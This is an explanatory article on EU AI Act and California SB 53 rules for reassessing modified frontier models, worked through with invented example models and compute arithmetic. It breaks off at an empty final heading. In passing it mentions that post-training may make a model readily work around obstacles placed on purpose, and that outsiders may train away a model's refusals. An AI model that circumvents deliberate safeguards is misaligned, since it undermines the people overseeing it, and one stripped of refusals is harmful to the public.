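# When a changed frontier AI model needs a new risk assessment: the EU rules, California's SB 53 and developers' practice

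## What can change in a released model, and which rules ask about it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on large collections of text, code and images and offer to the public through chat products or to other businesses through programming interfaces. After release, a developer may train the model further, connect it to the internet, write new software around it or let it compute for longer on each request, often without changing the product name.

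Before releasing a model, the developer usually examines what serious harm it could contribute to and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the model or its use later changes so that those findings no longer hold, the developer needs a fresh assessment, meaning a repeat of the full risk assessment. Whether a change requires one has had legal consequences in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. In both places the answer depends largely on words such as "significant", "materially" and "substantially".

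### From pre-training to inference compute

Alder is an invented language model. Its developer begins with pre-training, the very large run in which a model acquires general skills by learning to predict text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the start of this run as the beginning of a model's life. Alder's run takes 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that developers and regulators count to measure training compute. The run produces Alder's parameters, or weights, which are many billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input.

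At that size Alder falls under both sets of rules. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, any model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that later fine-tuning and modifications count towards it.

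After pre-training, Alder can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training is the training that follows this large first run. It includes fine-tuning, e.g., on written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer does some post-training before it releases Alder as a chat assistant. Three months later, it uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the pre-training compute, for reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Alder now writes working programs more often. Its propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do) may also have changed. For instance, it may more readily work around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

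Next the developer gives Alder tools: a web browser and a command line on which it can run the programs it writes. This changes Alder's affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do, but not its parameters. With a command line, Alder can attempt an attack on a server instead of only describing one as a chat assistant.

Tools usually come with scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, prompts or repeated attempts. Alder's scaffold splits a long assignment into steps, stores notes between them and feeds error messages back so that Alder tries again. A customer without access to the model's parameters could write much of this software too.

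Finally, the developer raises the inference compute, the computation that Alder may use to answer or act after training. Suppose that Alder solves a hacking exercise in 5% of single attempts. If 20 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and somebody has to recognise the one that worked, so the true figure would probably be lower. Even so, a model that looks harmless with little inference compute can look capable with much more, with the same parameters.

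The browser, the scaffold and the extra attempts do not add to Alder's training compute because they do not update its parameters. A regulator who measured change only by training compute would therefore detect the reinforcement learning but miss the later changes.

### Model and system

Under the AI Act, it matters whether a change affects an AI model or an AI system, because their providers have separate duties. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model, and found many of them unclear about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model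 consists of trained parameters and an architecture, the design that fixes how those parameters combine in a calculation. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

Under that definition, the reinforcement learning changed the Alder model itself, while the browser and the scaffold changed the system Alder runs in. The inference compute allowance is arguably part of the system too, since raising it doesn't change the model's parameters or architecture.

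The distinction has practical effects. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may have remained in the model, because the remedy applied only to the service.

The EU's rules for models cover more than a model's parameters. When a provider builds its own model into its own product and puts the product on the market, the model duties continue to apply alongside any duties for systems. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concerns models with systemic risk. In one of its recitals, signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant to models and not to systems, but that an assessment should consider, as far as the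 signatory can reasonably foresee, how the system around the model is built, which other software might use the model, and how much inference compute it will have. Although Alder's browser is not part of the model, Alder's developer therefore has to consider browsers when it assesses the model.

### What a risk assessment produces

The Safety and Security chapter also describes in detail what an assessment involves. A signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale risks to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that are specific to the most capable models. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists the four that a signatory must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological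 and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

For cyber offence, Alder's developer would have Alder attempt hacking exercises, ask specialists to probe it for dangerous behaviour, and perhaps measure how much its help improves people's performance. From these results and other evidence, such as records of past incidents, the developer estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the estimate with risk tiers that it defined beforehand, so that it cannot adjust its tolerance to suit a launch date. It judges the risk acceptable, usually on condition that certain safeguards are in place, such as training Alder to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for misuse. The developer sets out its reasoning in a Model Report, which signatories use to explain to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, why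 the risks are acceptable.

All of this describes Alder as it was during the test, with one set of parameters, one list of tools and one allowance of compute. An evaluator who tested the chat assistant learned little about what Alder does with a command line. A filter that reads users' messages may miss a harmful instruction that Alder picks up from a web page, and further training can make Alder less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer's judgement depends on both the measurements and the safeguards, so it can become wrong if either no longer holds, even if the reasoning was sound at the time.

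A developer can make an assessment last longer by testing Alder with tools and budgets that it has not yet offered to customers. Signatories must also leave a safety margin. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the margin must allow for capabilities that emerge after the assessment and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. How much change an assessment can cover therefore depends on how widely the developer tested, so the same update may require a new assessment from one company but not from another.

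Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose in advance. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or affordances, so a change can prompt a test even if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Bad results may lead to a full assessment, in which the signatory may keep the parts of its earlier work that are still appropriate.

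### Three texts and their legal force

| | Commission guidelines | EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | European Commission, 18 July 2025 | Outside experts drafted it; the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 | California legislature; the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 |
| Legal force | Not binding, but the basis for Commission enforcement | Voluntary | Binding statute, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
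| In effect from | 2 August 2025, when the duties they interpret began to apply | 2 August 2025, when adherence began to count towards compliance | 1 January 2026 |
| Whom it binds | Nobody directly; addressed to providers and to those who modify others' models | Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
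| Words for change | "significant change" | "have changed or are likely to change materially" | "substantially modified" |

The phrases in the last row are similar, but each applies to a different decision. The Commission uses "significant change" to decide when a downstream modifier, someone other than the provider who alters an existing model, becomes a provider. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a signatory of the Code, a material change is a reason to revisit its safety documents, including the Model Report. California requires a developer to publish a new transparency report on its website for a substantially modified model. The same update could easily meet one of these descriptions but not the others.

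Only SB 53 is itself law. The European Commission says its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. It also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines while assessing each case individually. Departing from the guidelines is not itself a violation, but a company that does so should expect to defend its reading of the Act to the Commission.

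The Code gives a signatory a way to show that it complies with the Act's duties on model providers, which are compulsory whether or not the company signs. The Commission calls adherence to the Code only a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance", and according to its drafters, adherence is not conclusive evidence. CSET described the protection as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof of compliance with the Act. This appears to overstate it, because the Commission reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards under the Act.

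The Commission expects a company that has not signed the Code to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It warns that such a company may receive more requests for information, including about modifications over the model's whole lifecycle. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

The Commission could not enforce the model duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security,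 independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that date to the model throughout its lifecycle. On the Commission's reading, an update by the original provider in 2026 does not by itself bring the deadline forward.

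### The other "substantial modification"

The AI Act also defines "substantial modification", a term that is easy to confuse with all of these. Under Article 3(23), it means a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The term matters for high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, which need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

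Suppose a software company builds Alder into a product that screens job applications, and later repurposes the product to recommend dismissals. This change of purpose is probably a substantial modification of the system, although nobody has changed Alder's parameters. By contrast, Alder's reinforcement learning might require its developer to update the Model Report even if no high-risk product contains Alder.

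The timetables also differ. The duties on model providers already apply, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design is "significantly changed" afterwards. This test, too, applies to systems, and it is unrelated to the "significant change" in the Commission's guidelines on models.

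Secondary sources sometimes confuse the terms. The summary of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a "substantial modification" in how a model is used or integrated as a reason for a new full assessment. The Code uses the word "materially", and the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) plays no part in that decision.

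## First step: establish who made the change

The EU and California rules apply only to certain actors, so we first need to establish who changed the model. Training Alder has taken 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP so far. Suppose someone adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a little over a third of that total. If Alder's developer does this, the Commission still regards the result as Alder, and the developer must keep its existing documents and risk assessment up to date. If another company holds a copy of the parameters, runs the same training for its own purposes and releases the result in the EU, it probably becomes the provider of the modified model, because it has passed the one-third compute test for downstream modifiers.

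In California the burden falls differently. The developer may have to publish a new transparency report, while the other company probably owes nothing.

### The lifecycle rule

Under the AI Act's recitals, providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Section 2.2 of the European Commission's guidelines states that this lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission sets no limit on how extensive this development can be.

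The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because some development techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Developers merge the parameters of several models, store parameters less precisely to save memory (quantisation), or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Some cases remain difficult. A small model distilled from Alder could count as later development of Alder, but if the developer gives it a large pre-training run of its own, it arguably begins a new lifecycle.

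A contractor that fine-tunes Alder at the developer's request acts "on behalf of" the developer, so it does not become a downstream modifier, even if its staff do all the work.

The lifecycle rule doesn't exempt a provider from assessing its changes. The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and continuously assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission allows it to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Whether the original provider needs a new assessment therefore depends little on whether an update creates a new model. For signatories of the Code, the rules on updating the Model Report set more specific triggers.

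The European Commission had considered a different approach. Its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, would have allowed a provider's own modification to create a "distinct model". For the duties on all general-purpose models, the threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For the duties on models with systemic risk, the modification also had to change systemic risk significantly, which the Commission would have presumed above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Smaller modifications would have produced only a new "model version".

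Alder's first round of reinforcement learning used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the higher threshold. Under the draft, the developer would presumably have had to document the resulting model and assess its systemic risks separately. A new version could also have warranted a new risk assessment, but the draft left it to the Code to specify when.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the two texts and concludes that later development by the original provider now never creates a new model. This returned the European Commission to its position before the draft, when it had written that different stages of a model's development "do not constitute different models".

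The draft would have given providers and regulators a measurable point at which the work had to start again. But its thresholds were fixed amounts of compute, regardless of the model's size. The higher one equals a third of the compute behind a model that barely reaches 10^25 FLOP, but less than 2% of Alder's pre-training run. Almost any serious post-training of a large model would therefore have created a distinct model. The final rule avoids this but relies more on the provider's judgement about when to reassess the model.

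### Crossing 10^25 FLOP after release

Later development belongs to the same model, so the compute it uses counts toward the model's training total. Birch, another invented model, used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, which is below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A year after release, its provider plans another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission.

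A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies usually allocate computing power before a run begins, so Birch's provider probably has to give notice before training finishes. Once Birch passes the threshold, its provider must do a full systemic risk assessment of a product that may have been on sale for a year without one. For this reason, the Commission asks providers whose first estimate falls below the threshold to monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

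The count covers more than training runs. If a provider generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, and the examples are not publicly accessible, the compute for all 100 counts. The count excludes evaluations, red-teaming (attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour) and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. For Birch, the true figure could be between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a provider near the threshold could honestly report an estimate on either side of it.

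The Commission's general rule is that providers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This appears to include training after release, since the Commission also instructs providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, which would make little sense if the count stopped at release. But Recital 111 of the Act describes the relevant compute as that used to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue before the Court of Justice that later training should not count.

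Birch's provider could also accept the figure but argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't belong in the class. The provider has to supply the evidence, and it remains subject to the duties while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards won't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a response to systemic risk, not as proof that the model poses none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. Further training that makes Birch much more capable could therefore end the exemption.

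### Models on the market before August 2025

The lifecycle rule also explains why retraining does not bring forward the August 2027 deadline for older models. Article 111(3) of the Act ties that deadline to the model's first release in the EU, and the Commission regards the retrained model as the same model. The 2026 changes to the Act left the deadline in place, and it appears in both Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published after the amending regulation, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

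A company that released a model in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, even if in 2026 it used more compute on reinforcement learning for that model than it had on the original pre-training. A competitor that reached the same capabilities with a new pre-training run and released its model in September 2025 would have had to comply from the day of release.

A third party that changes an older model also has less time to comply than the original provider. Clifford Chance (2025) reads the guidelines to mean that the rules should apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes an older model, although it expects questions about how this works in practice. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* likewise concludes that a downstream modifier above the compute threshold must comply immediately. If the original provider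 and a third party made the same change to the same model in 2026, the provider could therefore have a year's grace period while the third party had to comply at once.

The wording of the Act supports the Commission. It defines placing on the market as the *first* making available of a model in the EU, which can happen only once per model. If the retrained version is the same model, its release in 2026 is not a new placing on the market, and nothing in Article 111(3) removes the grace period. There is also a practical argument for the Commission's position, since a provider that lost its extra time whenever it retrained a model would have a reason to delay retraining, including retraining that makes the model safer.

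On the other side, a transition period is meant to give companies time to bring existing products into line. A company that adds major new capabilities in 2026 is making a new decision, knowing the rules, and could reasonably do the corresponding safety work at the same time. The Commission's reading also gives companies a reason to build on an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one. And it is hard to reconcile with how the Commission treats outsiders. The Commission expects an outsider's modification to change systemic risk significantly if it uses more than a third of the original compute, yet the same training has the same effect on the parameters when the original provider does it.

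Most older high-risk systems escape the Act unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission explains in an FAQ that older general-purpose models come under it in August 2027 in any case, so a trigger based on change is less necessary for them. On balance, the Commission's reading fits the text better. Some heavily altered models can remain outside the duties under this reading, but only until August 2027.

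The Commission's guidelines do not cover a model from before August 2025 that crosses 10^25 FLOP through further training in 2026, so the deadline for its provider is unclear. Under the lifecycle rule, the provider appears to have until August 2027 to meet all of the duties, including notification. A cautious provider would still notify the Commission within the usual two weeks.

### Customers who fine-tune through an API

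It is less clear who did the training when a customer fine-tunes a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software use a model on the provider's servers. Typically, the customer uploads examples of the answers it wants and starts the training with a command. The provider's computers run the training and store the altered parameters. The customer can then send requests to its own version without receiving a copy.

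A hospital group might fine-tune Alder in this way on thousands of its own discharge letters. The group chose the data and the purpose, but the developer's machines changed the parameters, which the developer can delete. In a footnote to Section 3.2, the Commission says that one must decide case by case whether the original provider or a downstream actor made the modification. It says an important factor "may be" who controls the model's weights, and gives fine-tuning through an API as the example.

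This suggests that the developer made the change, since the hospital group never controls the weights. If that is right, the customised Alder is part of Alder's lifecycle, and the developer's continuous risk assessment has to account for what customers can do with the fine-tuning service. The developer is also better placed to do this, as it can inspect uploaded data and test the results. If the developer had instead given the hospital group a copy of the weights to train on its own machines, the group would be a downstream modifier.

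The footnote is tentative, however, and the facts can point the other way. The hospital group is not working for Alder's developer, which may know little about the letters or the clinical setting. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes a company that puts another firm's model into its own branded chatbot, possibly through an API, and fine-tunes it modestly. CMS measures that fine-tuning by its effect on the model and by compute, as one would for an outsider. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has since explained that duties can shift with the level of modification and with "operational control over the resulting system". Operational control could include much that control of the weights does not, such as deciding who may use the system and for what.

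For a small fine-tuning job, the hospital group does not take on the duties of a model provider, whoever made the change. Either the developer made it and the group did not modify the model, or the group made it using compute far below the threshold. Who made the change matters when a customer buys a very large amount of training through an API. Treating the customer as the modifier could make it a provider with systemic-risk duties, although it cannot inspect the parameters it would have to assess and secure.

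### Developers and deployment under SB 53

California's law has no equivalent of the lifecycle rule. It regulates developers according to their computing power and revenue, and it requires a transparency report for each deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Act, including the definitions that determine who must publish the report.

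A *frontier model* is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many different tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The statute counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer later adds another 2 × 10^25, just as Birch crossed the EU's lower threshold.

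A *frontier developer* has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A company can fall under the law before its run reaches 10^26 operations, because the definition covers compute that the developer "intends to use". A *large frontier developer* is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The same update could therefore require a published risk summary from one company but not from another.

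*Deploying* a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. If Alder's developer lets an outside laboratory test a retrained Alder, or uses it only among its own staff, it has not deployed it and owes no transparency report yet. The EU's concept of placing a model on the market is wider in one respect, because it can include internal use that is essential for providing a service to others. A model is placed on the EU market only once, whereas a developer can deploy successive versions in California and may owe a report for each.

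### Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model

The second company described at the start of this section added 8 × 10^25 operations to a copy of Alder. Whether that made it a frontier developer depends on two provisions that support different answers.

The definition of a frontier model counts the operations used in the original training run and in later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and it does not say that the developer must have built the preceding model. On that basis, the altered Alder is a frontier model trained with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and the company trained it, at least in part. Short summaries of the law make this conclusion look natural. The Future of Privacy Forum, for instance, describes frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of such models and mentions that the count is cumulative.

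However, the full definition of a frontier developer also requires the developer itself to have used, or plan to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The better reading is that an outsider becomes a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and the company used only 8 × 10^25. One could argue that all 3 × 10^26 operations count for the company because the threshold includes the original run, but it is a stretch to say that the company "used" computing power for training that Alder's developer did before the company was involved.

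The history of the law supports this reading. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, expressly covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. SB 53 has no such rule. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes it as "much narrower" and aimed at developers who use an extraordinarily high amount of compute. Omitting a rule from a later bill is weak evidence of what legislators intended, but here it is consistent with the wording.

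On this reading, California's test for outsiders is a fixed amount of compute, while the EU's is a share of the original model's compute, so a company can meet either test without meeting the other. Adding 8 × 10^25 operations to Alder probably makes a company a provider in the EU but not a frontier developer in California. Adding 2 × 10^26 operations to a model that took 10^27 to train would probably make it a frontier developer in California but not a provider in the EU, because that is a fifth of the original compute but twice California's threshold.

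It also means that a modified frontier model can reach the public in California without anyone having to publish a transparency report on the modification. Alder's developer did not deploy the altered version, and the company that did is not a frontier developer. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not make developers liable for what others do with their models downstream. The legislature could still change this. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

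## Downstream modifiers in the EU: the one-third compute test

The company that trained its copy of Alder for another 8 × 10^25 FLOP probably becomes a provider in the EU, although no article of the AI Act says so. Recital 97 says only that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act leaves open which modifications have this effect and who must then comply. Section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines sets the threshold for an outsider's modification at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

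### Significant change and the one-third criterion

The European Commission takes the view that most modifications should not make anyone a provider. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified version only if it has significantly changed how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. This test adapts an idea from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

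A change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is enough. Teaching a text model to interpret images could make it more general, and heavy reinforcement learning on programming could make it more capable. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could increase systemic risk without making it more capable.

Because it is hard to judge in advance whether a modification is "significant", the Commission adds an indicative criterion, which is that the outsider's modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Alder, which was trained with 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The outsider must also place the modified model on the EU market, so a company that keeps the model in its laboratory is not a provider, however much compute it used.

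It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its modification changes a model significantly but uses less than a third of the original compute. Suppose a company spends 10^20 FLOP on removing Alder's refusals and publishes the result. It has used less than a millionth of Alder's training compute, but it has arguably changed the systemic risk a great deal. CMS treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) similarly describes a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption above one third. On these readings, the company could be a provider. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original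 compute, which makes the compute criterion sound like the whole test.

The FAQ is probably the better guide to enforcement. The Commission chose a compute figure so that small modifiers could easily tell that the rules do not apply to them, and pursuing companies far below that figure would defeat this purpose. But neither document binds the Court of Justice. The Court would start from the Act, and the Act contains no compute test for modifiers.

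### What goes into the count

Annex A.1 of the guidelines defines "training compute" differently depending on the model's class. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, it counts the cumulative compute, which includes nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even for samples that were discarded.

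Suppose a company wants to improve a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate practice problems and 8 × 10^23 to train the model on them. The original is not a model with systemic risk, so only the training counts, which is 27% of the original's training compute. If every figure were ten times larger, the original would be a model with systemic risk. Generating the problems would then count too, bringing the share to 40%, above the one-third threshold.

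The same reasoning probably applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on attempts it generated itself. The Commission does not discuss those attempts specifically, but they look like non-public synthetic data. For a model with systemic risk, a company should therefore count the compute used to generate them, which can be a large part of the total.

Some developers merge existing models, for instance by averaging their parameters. This takes almost no compute, but the Commission includes the compute used to train those models in the merged model's cumulative total. If a company merges a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with another of 2 × 10^25, the total is 5 × 10^25. The guidelines do not specify whether the second model's compute also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, the modification used 67% of the first model's compute. If it does not, the company can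 change a model thoroughly with almost no compute counted toward the one-third test, which would defeat the purpose of the rule on merging.

The rules treat distillation more leniently. An outsider who trains a model on text generated by Alder does not count the 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP that trained Alder, because the Commission excludes the parent model's training compute. The compute used to generate the text can count only if the text is private, because published text may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

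The exclusions for evaluations and reward models apply to modifiers too. The Commission also excludes compute used for experiments that improve a model only through what staff learned from them, and for recomputation to save memory.

### Working out the share

For a common type of large language model, the European Commission offers an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

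Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to calculate how the parameters should change. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens count each time.

Cedar, another invented model, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

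6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A hospital group holds a copy of Cedar's parameters and fine-tunes it on 50,000 discharge letters of about 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 1.5 × 10^8 tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^8) = 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The hospital group has used a hundred-thousandth of Cedar's training compute. To reach the one-third threshold, it would have to train on five trillion tokens, or five billion letters.

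The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. For a model of this kind, ignoring synthetic data, a downstream modifier therefore exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission uses this relationship to justify a relative threshold. Training on the same additional data requires more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the two differently. The Commission also wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

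The amount of training an outsider can add without crossing the line still depends on how long the original developer trained the model, which the outsider may have no way of knowing. Among the unnamed models that the Commission uses as examples, one has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another has 2.5 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion. An outsider could add up to 12 trillion tokens to the smaller model but only 4 trillion to the larger one. This difference may be defensible, because more data usually improves a model less if it has already trained on a lot.

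### When the original figure is unknown

The European Commission provides substitute thresholds for a modifier who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

These figures can change the result. Elm took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a software company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for further training. If the company knows Elm's figure, its share is 10%, well below one third. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company exceeds it and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

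| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Line if the figure is known | Line if it is unknown | How much lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 22 times |
| Elm | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| Birch | 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 80 times |
| Cedar | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times |

The substitute threshold is stricter in every row because it assumes that the original model was trained with the least compute that would normally put it in its class. The main exception is a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk although it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If such a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a modifier who knows that figure and twice as high for one who doesn't.

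Under the hardware assumptions in the Commission's annex, an Nvidia H100 processor running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 78 days to reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and about 19 hours to reach 3.3 × 10^22. A reasonably well-funded start-up could therefore exceed the lower threshold without intending to.

A modifier can often avoid the substitute by estimating the original model's training compute. For its own examples, the Commission calculated training compute from parameter and token counts or from the processor hours that developers had published in their model cards, the public descriptions that accompany many models. If an open model comes with that information, a modifier can do the same, so it cannot claim not to know the figure and has no reason to want to.

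If the developer publishes little, the Act may not help a modifier much in finding the original model's training compute. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the technical documentation that providers keep for authorities covers computational resources. The FAQ's description of the documentation for companies that build on the model mentions tasks, technical integration, input and output formats and training data, but not compute. The AI Office can therefore obtain the figure a modifier needs, while the modifier may have to rely on the original provider to share it voluntarily. If a provider keeps its training compute secret, companies that modify its model are also more likely to become providers themselves.

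According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the April 2025 draft set the threshold for modifiers of systemic-risk models at a third of 10^25 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model, and the AI Office assumed that no existing modification had reached it. The Commission then made the threshold relative to the original model's compute, which raised it more than twentyfold for a model as large as Alder. It kept the old figure only for modifiers who do not know the original's compute.

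### Estimates that straddle the line

The European Commission's 30% error margin applies to any estimation method, provided the result reflects the provider's best judgement. The compute share is one estimate divided by another, so the errors in the two estimates can add up.

Suppose Elm's provider has published an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and an outsider estimates its own modification at 1.5 × 10^25. The reported share is 30%, just below one third. But Elm's true figure could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^25, and the modification's from 1.05 to 1.95 × 10^25, so the true share could be as low as 16% or as high as 56%. If both estimates can be off by the full 30% margin, the true share could be above or below one third whenever the reported share is between about 18% and 62%.

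The guidelines do not explain how to treat such cases. The Commission asks for a best judgement, so a company whose honest estimate is 30% can reasonably consider itself below the threshold. It should record its method, assumptions and uncertainties, as the Commission expects of providers in any case. Without that record, the company would struggle to show later that it had not chosen its assumptions to stay under the threshold.

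### What the new provider has to do

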